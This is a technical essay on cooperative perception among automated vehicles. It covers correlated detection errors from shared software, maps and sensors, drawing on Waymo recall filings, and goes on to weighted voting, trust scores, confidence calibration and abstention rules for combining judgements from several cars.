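Two cars can share training data without their makers knowing it. Developers often start from a pretrained network, which someone else has trained on a very large collection of images, and adjust it for traffic. If two detectors start from the same network and it responds weakly to certain shapes, both may inherit the weakness. Carmakers also buy cameras and radars that come with the supplier's perception software. Cars of different makes may therefore contain the same detector, and a single make may use detectors from different suppliers.

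Recent evidence on separately developed networks comes from language models, so it bears on vehicles only indirectly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models that shared a developer or architecture. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. If perception stacks followed the same pattern, the remaining errors of rival stacks would become more alike as the stacks improved.

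In *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis*, Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues (2024) had several language models, including GPT-4, vote on whether financial news was positive, negative or neutral. The majority did hardly better than a single model, and they conclude that the models' errors were not independent. That may be right, but the result doesn't prove it. A majority can also fail to beat its best member when the errors are independent but the members differ in accuracy, and a majority of correlated voters can still beat a single voter. To find out why a vote failed, a tester has to compare the errors case by case, as Gottschalk and colleagues did.

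None of these measurements compares the perception stacks of two carmakers, so a builder can't use their values of ρ for a mixed group and has to measure ρ on the actual cars.

To know whether two stacks are really different, the builder also has to ask suppliers which pretrained networks, datasets and detection modules they use. The radio messages don't include this information, because ETSI's format lets a sender describe its sensors but has no field for the origin or version of its perception software.

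### One software release across a fleet

Cars that run the same software release share its faults. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone.

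According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists 444 vehicles with this software.

Both accounts describe a prediction error, not a missed detection, so a vote on whether an object was in the lane would not have prevented the second collision. A vote on where the pickup would be two seconds later might also have failed, because both cars would have used the same faulty method. A message that the first car had just hit something would have helped the second car more, because it would have been new information rather than another judgement from the same software.

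A new release can also bring a fault to thousands of cars within weeks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then drove on because the software treated them as blocking the bus. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour but no collisions. If a tester had measured the fleet's error correlation in July, the result would have described software that most of the cars no longer ran two months later.

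Other shared faults last for years. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 Waymo vehicles and lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. It attributes the collisions to how the software detected or responded to the objects, without separating the two causes. A chain across a road is thin and returns few lidar points, so the vehicles may have shared a blind spot in perception.

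Several Waymo cars made similar mistakes at roadworks within a short time. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing gives two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It doesn't specify whether the seven cars met the same roadworks. Even so, if three of them had voted that a lane was open, their agreement would have been weak evidence that it was.

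Waymo updated all the affected cars by the end of June, but the fault returned in another form. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports 11 more entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The resulting recall covered 4,488 vehicles with the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so the differences between the generations did not prevent them from sharing the fault. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that NHTSA is investigating whether the earlier school-bus update worked, since most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

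These filings show that cars with the same software can repeat one another's mistakes, but not how often they do. A recall covers every car with the faulty software, however few have failed. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) concerns 105 vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the event that led to the recall as the only one of its kind. To calculate ρ, we would also need to know how many cars met a similar scene and handled it correctly.

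Some of the faults also lie outside perception. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes cars that detected a flooded lane on a fast road but might slow down instead of stopping. Combining judgements from several vehicles would not have corrected this, because the cars had already detected the water.

Even identical cars can improve one another's coverage by seeing from different positions. The November recalls also followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Tiền Phong, a Waymo car obeyed the officer's signal to stop, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of him. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. A second Waymo car with the same software and a clear view of the officer could have reported that he had not yet waved anyone on.

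One remedy is to run two software releases at once, so that a new fault doesn't affect every car in a group, but cars on the older release then keep faults that the newer one has fixed. Waymo needed just over three weeks, from 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024, to update all its cars after the collisions with the pickup, and permanently mixing releases would have left some of them unrepaired for longer. It makes more sense to introduce each release gradually, compare its errors with those of the old one on the same scenes, and finish the rollout once the new release has proved better.

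A shared fault can also cut off reports from a whole group of vehicles at once. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, that stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road. An ego vehicle that depends on reports from one fleet could lose all of them in the same minute, so it has to remain safe without them.

### A shared map

Many automated cars carry a detailed map of lane edges, crossings and kerbs, which the software compares with what the sensors detect. A mistake in the map affects every car that uses it, at the same place each time. For example, if the map shows a crossing ten metres from its true position, the software in several cars may predict pedestrians in the wrong place.

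In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score. The pole was in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

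The recall covered 672 vehicles that shared the same map and software. The sensors were supposed to provide a check on the map, but the software gave the pole too low a score. Any other car in the fleet would have had the same gap in its map and the same scoring method. Waymo corrected both the map and the software in every affected car within about two weeks of the collision.

Builders may want to keep some shared inputs, such as maps. In Karge's model, copying an accurate signal can make a small group more reliable even though it raises the correlation, and a good map works the same way. The roadworks in Phoenix in April 2026 had been planned, so an up-to-date map of closures could have kept all six cars out. A sensible remedy is to keep the map but let each car's sensors overrule it. If a car detects an object where the map shows a clear road, it should report both the object and the conflict,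 so that the ego vehicle doesn't count the map as separate evidence.

### One type of sensor

Cars close enough to help one another usually share the same weather. Each type of sensor works poorly in some conditions, and those conditions affect every car that relies on it. Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels, hiding a pedestrian who is in front of the glare. Rain on the lens blurs the picture, and at night there may be too little light. Engadget reports that Tesla, whose driving software relies on cameras, faced a federal investigation into how that software handled reduced visibility.

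Fog is harder on lidar than drivers might expect, because the light has to travel through it twice. Apart from the normal loss with distance, the share of the light that returns from an object at distance R is about

exp(−2αR), where α ≈ 3.9 / visibility

When visibility is 100 metres, about 4% of a lidar's light survives the round trip to a pedestrian 40 metres away. A pedestrian who returns only a few dozen lidar points in clear air may then return almost none. Every car with lidar at that distance has the same problem, regardless of its manufacturer or software. But about 31% of the light survives the round trip from 15 metres away, so a partner vehicle with the same sensor can still help if it is closer.

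Spray causes the opposite error. Water thrown up by a lorry's wheels can reflect enough light to look like a solid object, and several cars with lidar behind the lorry may all report it. A majority rule would then accept the spray as a real obstacle.

Radar works much better in fog than cameras or lidar because its waves, about four millimetres long, are far larger than the droplets. However, it gives a coarser picture and can produce false objects when its signal bounces off metal barriers or parked cars. A group of vehicles that combines cameras, lidar and radar is therefore less likely to fail all at once in any one kind of weather. A car with only cameras gains a lot from a partner with radar, but a car with all three sensors already has most of that diversity.

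Averaging test results over all weather can hide shared failures. Two cameras may have a low error correlation over a whole year and still fail together nearly every time the sun is low. Vehicles in a group face the same conditions at the same time, so testers should measure joint errors separately for glare, fog, rain and darkness.

### A similar viewpoint

Two cars driving one behind the other see the same side of a pedestrian against the same background, while an oncoming car or one on a side street sees another side. Viewing from different positions can therefore reduce the correlation between their errors even when the cars are identical, as the results from the two radars in CoVeRaP suggest.

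Gottschalk and colleagues tested the effect of viewpoint with rough three-dimensional models of handwritten digits. They trained five networks, each on flat images of the digits from a different angle. For comparison, they trained five networks that all saw the same images of letters. The next table gives results for the networks trained separately in the usual way. The rows for independent errors are calculated from the average accuracy with the binomial formula.

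| | Five networks, same image | Five networks, different angles |
|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| One network right, on average | 91% | 75% |
| At least three of five right | 92% | 82% |
| At least three of five right if independent | 99.4% | 90% |
| All five wrong | 4% | 3% |
| All five wrong if independent | 0.0006% | 0.1% |

A vote among five networks added about one percentage point, out of a possible eight, when the networks saw identical images, and seven points, out of a possible 15, when they saw images from different angles. (Gottschalk and colleagues report 96% for independent networks with identical images, but their formula gives more than 99%.) Changing the angle reduced the correlation far more than changing the training data did in the earlier experiment.

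But all five networks were still wrong on 3% of the digits, about 30 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Some digits must have been hard to recognise from every angle, much like a shared blind spot that a new viewpoint doesn't remove. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of angle, because the networks with different angles had a different task, less training data and lower accuracy. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their toy sensors don't directly represent cameras, lidar and radar.

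Part of the gain from different angles came from coverage, because each network saw parts of the digit that were hidden from the others. For detecting a pedestrian, a car viewing from another direction helps more than the next car in the queue, whether the gain comes from coverage or from less similar errors. A roadside unit high on a pole can provide another view when no such car is near.

### When diversity costs more than it gains

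A partner with a different sensor or stack may make errors that are less correlated with the ego vehicle's, but it may also make more of them. Suppose the ego vehicle has lidar, misses 2% of pedestrians and accepts any report from its partner. If the partner is a similar lidar car that also misses 2%, and the two cars' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 1.02% of pedestrians, because the partner misses about half of those the ego vehicle misses.

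A camera car could take the partner's place. The weaker it is, the lower its correlation has to be before the pair does better:

| Camera car's own miss rate | It beats the second lidar car if ρ is below |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 40% | 0.03 |

If the camera car misses more than 51% of pedestrians, it can't beat the second lidar car unless its errors are negatively correlated with the ego vehicle's. These limits apply only to misses, and a weaker partner often raises more false alarms too.

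Weak members hurt a majority vote even more. Suppose two camera cars that each miss 10% of pedestrians join a lidar car that misses 2%, and all their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three misses 1.4% of pedestrians. Under the shared-signal model, three lidar cars with 2% misses each and a correlation of 0.25 miss 1.1%, so in this example full independence doesn't make up for the camera cars' lower accuracy.

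The measurements are consistent with this. The networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on separate photographs had a lower correlation than those trained on shared data, but were both wrong more often. In the Nanjing study, late fusion also had lower average precision with mixed sensors than with lidar alone, though average precision doesn't show how many objects every vehicle missed.

A partner that is weak on average can still help if it is often right when the ego vehicle is wrong. Suppose a radar car misses 10% of all pedestrians but only a fifth of those that the lidar car misses, perhaps because most of the lidar's misses occur in fog. The pair then misses 0.4% of all pedestrians, less than half as many as two lidar cars would. A builder comparing partners should therefore look first at how often each one is right in the scenes where the ego vehicle is wrong, and then at the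 false alarms each would add. Average accuracy and ρ determine the first figure only when taken together.

Diversity also costs money, because every additional stack needs its own tests, updates and repairs. When engineers find a fault in one stack, they also have to check the others. If a company can afford to test only one stack thoroughly, using that stack alone may well be better than using two half-tested ones.

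### Letting unlike vehicles cooperate

Any car can use another car's object list, but one network's features are normally meaningless to a different network. HEAL, a framework that Lu, Hu and colleagues published in 2024, solves this by fitting each new type of vehicle to a common standard:

1. The developers train one type of vehicle, for example cars with a certain lidar. This produces an encoder, which turns sensor data into features, and a common network that fuses features and detects objects.
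2. They freeze the common network so that it no longer changes.
3. The maker of a new type of vehicle trains only its own encoder, using its own data, until the frozen network can detect objects from the new features.
4. The new vehicle can then exchange features with all the others.

The new maker doesn't have to reveal its training data, and nobody has to retrain the existing vehicles' models. Lu and colleagues report that adding three new types of vehicle this way required training 91.5% fewer parameters than earlier methods did.

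HEAL makes cooperation possible, but it can't make a camera as accurate as a lidar. Guo and colleagues built their mixed groups on it, and average precision was 0.07 to 0.22 lower than with lidar alone, depending on the intermediate fusion system.

The common network may also make the vehicles' errors more alike. In HEAL, every encoder must produce features that suit one fusion and detection network, so any weakness in that network affects the whole group. If it rarely detects people carrying boards, a new camera with its own encoder may not help. In STAMP, a framework published in 2025 by Gao, Xu and colleagues, each vehicle keeps its own encoder and detector and adds two small converters. One translates its features into a common format, and the other translates incoming features into the vehicle's own format. Because each vehicle makes the final detection with its own network, the vehicles'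 errors could remain more distinct, although the common format may lose details that a particular detector needs.

A builder who chooses a framework of this kind should therefore test it for shared errors as well as accuracy. With late fusion, each car finishes its judgement before it receives anything from the others, so if two makers' stacks fail in different scenes, sharing object lists preserves that difference.

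## Choosing whose judgement counts

When cars share object lists, the ego vehicle has to decide how much to rely on each sender. A majority vote weights every car equally, so it can be less accurate than the best car alone if that car is much better than the others. Suppose one car is right 95% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two weaker cars correct the best car's error in 1.8% of all cases but overrule its correct judgement in 15.2%, so the majority is right only 81.6% of the time.

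### Weights from reliability

Suppose for now that a pedestrian is on the crossing in half of all scenes, that a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, and that each car is equally reliable with and without a pedestrian. A car that is right 95% of the time is 19 times as likely to report a pedestrian who is there as one who isn't (0.95/0.05). Its report therefore multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 19, and its judgement that the crossing is empty divides them by 19. If the cars' errors are independent, the ego vehicle can multiply the factors from all the cars. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum in which a car with reliability p has the weight

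w = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The ego vehicle adds the weights of the cars that report a pedestrian, subtracts the weights of those that don't, and accepts the report if the result is positive. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) points out that only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the decision.

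| Car right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

In the example, the best car has a weight of 2.94 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.81, so the best car always decides and the group is right 95% of the time. Eight cars that are each right 60% of the time would have to agree to outvote it. Two cars could together outvote it if each were right more than 81.3% of the time, and the weighted vote of the three would then be the same as an ordinary majority vote.

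With only two cars, the more reliable one always decides. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that the pair is then exactly as good as its better member. A partner can still reduce the ego vehicle's misses under the one-of-two rule, but it also adds false alarms.

Weights help less when the cars are similarly reliable. Suppose five cars are right 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 70% of the time. A simple majority is right in 93.0% of cases and the weighted vote in 94.0%. A builder may decide that a gain of one percentage point doesn't justify measuring each car's reliability.

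### Separate weights for reports and for silence

When a car's miss and false-alarm rates differ, its reports and its silence need separate weights, as in the earlier odds calculation for equal cars. If a car detects a share d of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in a share f of empty scenes, its report multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is present by d/f, and its silence about a crossing it can see multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives the same kind of rule, written as a weighted sum, for sensors that send yes-or-no decisions to a central node.

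| Car and pedestrian | Detects | False alarms | A report multiplies the odds by | Silence divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar car, near | 98% | 1% | 98 | 49.5 |
| Camera car, near | 90% | 5% | 18 | 9.5 |
| Either car, distant | 40% | 2% | 20 | 1.6 |

Each car misses most distant pedestrians, but its report of one is slightly stronger evidence than a camera car's report of a near pedestrian. Its failure to report a distant pedestrian is very weak evidence that nobody is there. The formula for a single reliability is unsuitable here because it reverses any vote that is wrong more often than right by giving it a negative weight. In an example in *Online Mixture of Experts*, reversing the votes of an expert who is right only 10% of the time gives 90% accuracy. But if the ego vehicle gave a car a negative weight because the car misses 60% of distant pedestrians, it would treat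 the car's reports of pedestrians as evidence of an empty road.

Suppose two camera cars report a near pedestrian and the lidar car reports nothing. Together, these judgements multiply the odds that a pedestrian is there by 18 × 18 / 49.5, or 6.5. If a pedestrian is present in one scene out of 100, the odds are still 15 to 1 against, so the ego vehicle should brake only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may often be the case for a pedestrian.

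All these rates have to come from tests, and a short test can produce absurd weights. A car that is right in all 20 of its test scenes has a measured reliability of 100% and an infinite weight, so it would decide every vote. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* finds that a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief about each voter's reliability, gives an optimal rule when reliabilities are estimated. If every reliability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before testing, a car that gets 20 out of 20 right has an estimated reliability of 21/22 and a weight of ln 21, or 3.0. With 1,000 out of 1,000 right, its weight would be 6.9.

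### Ranking vehicles by how well they can see

Ranking vehicles takes less data than estimating their error rates. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) ranks vehicles by how well placed each one is to judge, and lets the best-placed vehicles correct the others. One vehicle ranks above another if it is at least as good on every measure of quality and better on at least one.

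The first example is a four-way junction with five vehicles that have identical cameras, each with a 100-degree field of view. The question is whether a pedestrian is on the crossing. The two measures are the share of the crossing in each vehicle's view and the number of pixels the pedestrian fills in its image.

| Vehicle | Reports a pedestrian | Pedestrian's size in pixels | Share of crossing in view |
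|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 3,766 | 66.7% |
| 1 | yes | 1,271 | 53.3% |
| 4 | yes | 915 | 60.0% |
| 3 | no | 748 | 22.2% |
| 5 | no | 0 | 26.7% |

Vehicle 2 is the best on both measures. Vehicles 1 and 4 can't be ranked against each other, because one has the larger image of the pedestrian and the other sees more of the crossing. Saidi and colleagues place vehicle 3 above vehicle 5, although by their own definition these two can't be ranked either.

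Under their two-expert rule, a vehicle changes its judgement only if two higher-ranked vehicles both contradict it. The rule works down the ranking, so a corrected judgement can then correct others. For the third-ranked vehicle, this amounts to a majority vote of the top three, with its own judgement deciding when the two experts disagree.

The two-expert rule corrects vehicles 3 and 5 in every ranking order in the study. A three-expert rule corrects them in only one of three orders, because in the other two the three experts don't all agree. But a simple majority of all five vehicles would also have reported the pedestrian, so the example doesn't show that ranking works better. Vehicle 3 gets a second opinion on something it could see, while vehicle 5 gains coverage, because the pedestrian doesn't appear in its image at all.

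### Twenty simulated systems

Saidi and colleagues then compared the rules in a simulation of 20 systems. They gave each system two random quality scores between 0 and 100%, and an error rate that fell linearly as quality rose. They drew the systems' judgements at random in 100 configurations and applied every rule to the same judgements. Before any sharing, 52.7% of the judgements were wrong.

| Rule | Errors introduced | Errors corrected |
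|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 20 | 50% | 8% |
| Best system decides | 3% | 50.4% |
| Two experts | 2% | 50.8% |

Corrections became rarer when more experts had to agree, falling from 46.7% with three experts to about 33% with four. Another rule, which followed the majority among systems of similar quality, introduced 30%.

The majority rule did badly because the average system was wrong more often than right. Condorcet's theorem implies that a majority of independent voters like this is wrong even more often than a single voter. If 21 independent voters are each right 47.3% of the time, their majority is right only about 40% of the time. The two-expert rule avoided this by keeping the weak systems out of the vote. The result is more a reason to choose voters carefully than to avoid majority voting.

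We can't calculate the net gain from the published percentages, because the study doesn't state what they are percentages of. They can't all be shares of the total number of judgements. Only 47.3% of the judgements were right to begin with, so the majority rule can't have changed 50% of the total from right to wrong.

Several printed formulas also contain mistakes. The formula for a correct judgement gives 1 when the judgement differs from the truth, so the labels for correct and wrong are swapped. The formula for changing a judgement only turns a yes into a no, but the junction example needs a no turned into a yes. The study also summarises its results in a ratio, collaborative reliability, which is supposed to equal 0.5 when the group corrects every error and introduces none. The ratio as defined in words would be zero in that case. If its first term counts the judgements that were right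 all along, the ratio would equal the share of judgements that were right before sharing, which is close to 0.5 only when about half were right at that stage, as in this group. The counts of introduced and corrected errors are easier to interpret than the ratio.

A second experiment varied the accuracy of the systems in the group. In the two weakest groups, with error rates of 80–95% and 26–90%, every rule on average introduced more errors than it corrected. In a mixed group, where the worst systems erred almost 64% of the time, the two-expert rule did best. In the best group, with error rates of 0–22%, the majority rule beat the two-expert rule. This is what we would expect if the systems erred independently. With 21 such systems, each erring 11% of the time, more than half would be wrong together only a few times in a million.

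Saidi and colleagues consider the mixed group the most realistic. But the best group seems more realistic for cars with a clear view of the same crossing, since a car that misjudged 64% of such scenes is unlikely to be allowed on the road. The mixed group better represents a scene in which some cars can barely see the pedestrian, and those cars' judgements should probably not be counted.

The simulation also makes the experts' task easier than it would be in traffic. It ranks systems by the same quality scores that determine their error rates, so the top-ranked systems are better on average, and the systems' errors have no shared cause. Suppose two experts each err 5% of the time and the ego vehicle errs half the time, independently of them. If the experts' errors are also independent of each other, both experts are wrong in 0.25% of cases, and they wrongly overrule a correct ego vehicle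 in 0.125%. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they do so in 1.3% of cases, about ten times as often. Two experts standing side by side with the same camera and software could easily have errors this strongly correlated.

### Weights from past performance

A vehicle's position says nothing about whether its software is any good. Some systems therefore weight each sender by its track record. Hurl, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *TruPercept*, built an early example for object detection and tested it on synthetic scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. It works in four steps:

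1. Each vehicle broadcasts its detections, and the others compare them with their own.
2. A vehicle that also detected the object passes on its own confidence as a rating. A vehicle that didn't detect it gives a low rating.
3. Each rating counts in proportion to how well the rater could see the object, which the system estimates from the number of its lidar points inside the reported box.
4. A central server averages the ratings of each sender's recent detections and broadcasts the result as the sender's trust score.

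The server is useful because cars in the dataset stayed near each other for only about 15 seconds on average, too short for one car to judge another.

Trust scores didn't meaningfully improve detection. Average precision for all cars within 140 metres was 36.3% with one vehicle and 31.5% with a trust-weighted average. The best version reached 36.7%, but it relied mainly on the ego vehicle's own detections and added other reports only where the ego vehicle had little or no view, so the small gain probably came from coverage. A simpler change, in which the ego vehicle kept its own detections but took each object's position and heading from the closest vehicle that had detected it, helped more, raising average precision for pedestrians from 57.3% to 61.0%.

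The trust scores also barely distinguished unreliable vehicles from normal ones. Hurl and colleagues made some vehicles unreliable by giving each detection a 10% chance of being removed and a 10% chance of having a false detection added at a random place. These vehicles ended with an average trust of 0.25, compared with 0.27 for normal vehicles. Only vehicles that deliberately inserted false objects in front of the ego vehicle scored clearly lower, at 0.13. A sender whose reports are mostly true keeps a good score, even if its occasional errors are dangerous.

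A deeper weakness of ratings by other vehicles is that they measure agreement rather than accuracy. If one car detects the man carrying a board and the rest miss him because they share a blind spot, the car that is right loses trust, and the others don't lower one another's scores. A builder needs a check that doesn't depend on the other cars' judgements, such as comparing a report with what the ego vehicle finds when it reaches the spot. *TruPercept* includes one such check for false alarms, which rules out a reported object if the ego vehicle's lidar beams pass through it and hit things behind it.

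### Old reports

A judgement loses value with age, since a pedestrian walking at 1.3 metres a second can leave the edge of the crossing within a second. *Active Learning-based Classification in Automated Connected Vehicles* (Abdellatif, Chiasserini and Malandrino, 2020) weights each sender's label by the sender's accuracy, A, and the freshness of its data, exp(−age). It uses the combined label to choose new training examples, but the same weights could apply to judgements about a crossing.

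One study compared three ways of combining labels, using a dataset of four types of vehicle, with four helpers and classifiers of different quality. A weighted sum was clearly more accurate than a simple majority. It weights each vote by exp(a × freshness + b × accuracy), where a and b are constants. It also beat a method called weighted majority voting, but that method may have lost because of its formula. As printed, the formula multiplies the probabilities of being right for only the cars that support a label. A label with one supporter at 0.9 therefore beats a label with one at 0.85, but a second supporter at 0.9 lowers its score to 0.81, and it loses. The log-odds rule avoids this because every additional supporter with a reliability above one half raises the score.

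Their weighted majority also multiplies accuracy by freshness to get the probability that a report is right. If age is in seconds, a report from a 90% accurate car drops to 33% after one second. Under the log-odds rule, it would then count as evidence against what it says. Old information should become uninformative, not wrong, so for a yes-or-no question the probability should fall towards 50%:

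p = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × freshness

After one second this gives 65%, and the weight falls from 2.2 to 0.6. How quickly freshness should fall depends on the object. A report of a parked lorry may remain useful for minutes.

### Confidence scores from different makers

Besides another car's general reliability, the ego vehicle can use the confidence that the car attaches to each object. But 80% confidence from one maker's system may correspond to 60% from another's. *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) identifies such mismatches as a problem for sharing object lists. *Multi-agent Collaborative Perception for Robotic Fleet* (2024) notes that a warehouse operator can reasonably assume all its robots use the same model, but that this assumption doesn't hold on public roads.

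A detector is well calibrated if 80% of the objects that it reports with 80% confidence are real. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework*, convert each detector's raw score s into a calibrated one:

c(s) = 1 − (1 − sᵃ)ᵇ

Each maker runs its detector on a public dataset and fits a and b by comparing the scores with the labels. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, an overconfident score of 0.8 becomes 0.64. The maker doesn't have to reveal its network, and the cars send the corrected scores with their boxes.

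The ego vehicle then merges the boxes with a rule that gives more weight to boxes that agree. Each box's score becomes the sum of the scores of all boxes that overlap it, including its own, weighted by overlap. Non-maximum suppression does not use this agreement. Xu and colleagues tested their method on simulated lidar data from OPV2V. The table gives average precision at an overlap of 0.7.

| Detectors in the group | One vehicle | Late fusion, not calibrated | Intermediate fusion, not calibrated | Xu and colleagues |
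|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.815 | 0.813 |
| Same design, different parameters | 0.602 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.750 |
| Different designs | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.571 | 0.784 |

When the vehicles' detectors had different designs, intermediate fusion did worse than one vehicle alone, while late fusion kept much of its gain. The new method improved on ordinary late fusion by about 0.06 in both mixed groups. This improvement can't all be attributed to calibration, because the method also changed the merging rule. In the group of identical detectors, where the scores already matched, the method gained 0.03, which suggests that roughly half of the improvement in the mixed groups came from making the scores comparable.

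Calibration on a public dataset also holds only for similar scenes. Detections given 80% confidence may be correct 80% of the time in clear weather but much less often in fog, so a builder should check calibration separately for each kind of scene that matters.

Even when scores are well calibrated, the ego vehicle must combine them without double-counting how common pedestrians are, because each score already reflects this. Suppose one scene in 100 has a pedestrian, and two cars with independent errors each put the chance of one at 80%. Each car has raised the odds from 1 in 99 to 4 to 1, a factor of 396. Applying this factor twice gives odds of about 1,600 to 1, whereas multiplying 4 by 4 counts the rarity of pedestrians twice and gives only 16 to 1. If both cars relied on the same misleading shadow, the second judgement would add nothing and the odds would stay at 4 to 1.

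### Letting unsure vehicles abstain

A car can help the group by not voting when it has evidence that its judgement is unreliable. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) models voters that estimate their own reliability by answering a series of practice questions, updating the estimate after learning whether each answer was right. Each voter then votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that its reliability exceeds one half.

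In Karge's simulations, half of the voters are right 75% of the time and half only 35%. Each voter first answers 19 practice questions. If it starts with no opinion of its own reliability and votes only when it is more than 50% confident, it needs at least ten right answers to vote. About 99% of the good voters and 9% of the poor ones pass this test, which raises the average reliability of those who vote from 55% to 72%. A group of 50 would then reach a correct majority about 99% of the time, compared with about 73% if everyone votes.

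Karge proves that the majority becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows, provided the average reliability stays above one half by a fixed margin and reliable voters don't become ever less likely to vote. His guarantee for finite groups is very conservative: for the group of 50, it gives a probability of at least 17% that the majority is correct.

A test that is too strict does harm. If voters had to be 99% confident, they would need at least 15 right answers out of 19, and more than half of the good voters would abstain. Karge's simulations show the same harm at very high thresholds.

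The model has two limits when applied to vehicles. First, Karge assumes independent errors and leaves shared sources to future work. If all the cars have learned that they are reliable, none will abstain in a shared blind spot, and the vote will give a wrong answer with high confidence. Second, his voters judge their reliability over all questions, whereas a car may be excellent at noon and poor in low sun. A car should therefore use its record in similar scenes to decide whether to abstain.

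Abstaining is a crude form of weighting, since it sets some weights to zero and leaves the others equal. If the ego vehicle already uses accurate weights, a car that is right 51% of the time hardly affects the result, so excluding it gains little. A car also shouldn't abstain from everything. In the case of the distant pedestrian, a failure to detect anyone is almost no evidence that nobody is there, so the car can leave it out, but it should still report a detection.

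In *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli, 2023), simulated robots weight one another's estimates continuously. The robots estimate what share of a floor is black, and each sends its estimate with a confidence that grows with the number of tiles it has seen and the accuracy of its sensor. A sensor that is right only half the time gets no weight. Sharing made the estimates faster and improved them most for robots with poor sensors. Each robot must be given its sensor's accuracy in advance, which is much harder to measure for a car in changing weather than for a robot telling black tiles from white.

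### Choosing helpers before they report

Radio capacity is limited, so the ego vehicle may have to choose its helpers before it knows their judgements. Sarlak and colleagues first select the helpers with the best combination of position, visual range and low motion blur, taking account of the radio channel. They then allocate transmission power and radio capacity among the chosen cars to send as much data as possible for the energy used. The best helpers may change within seconds as the cars move, so the method averages these factors over the period of cooperation.

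A car's general reliability doesn't capture some factors, such as motion blur. If a car passes the pedestrian at 14 metres a second and its camera's exposure lasts ten milliseconds, the camera moves 14 centimetres while taking the picture. That may be enough to blur a thin limb, so a slower car with an equally good camera may be the better helper.

For second opinions, the first helper should be the car that best corrects the ego vehicle's errors without adding too many false alarms. Each later helper should be the car that adds most to the group already chosen. Choosing the three cars with the highest individual accuracy could select three that run the same stack.

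### Three copies of one stack

Log-odds weights are correct only if the errors are independent. Suppose three cars run copies of one perception stack and are each right 80% of the time, while a fourth car runs a different stack and is right 90% of the time. The three copies agree that the crossing is empty, and the fourth car reports a pedestrian. If all the errors were independent, the copies' agreement would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely on an empty crossing as on an occupied one. The fourth car's report would be only 9 times as likely on an occupied crossing as on an empty one, so the copies would outweigh it.

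If the copies always made the same errors, their three votes would count as one judgement, which would change the odds by a factor of 4, and the fourth car's vote should outweigh them. The next table applies the shared-signal model from the discussion of correlation to the cases in between. The last column gives the number of independent votes, from cars that are right 80% of the time, that would be equivalent to the copies' agreement.

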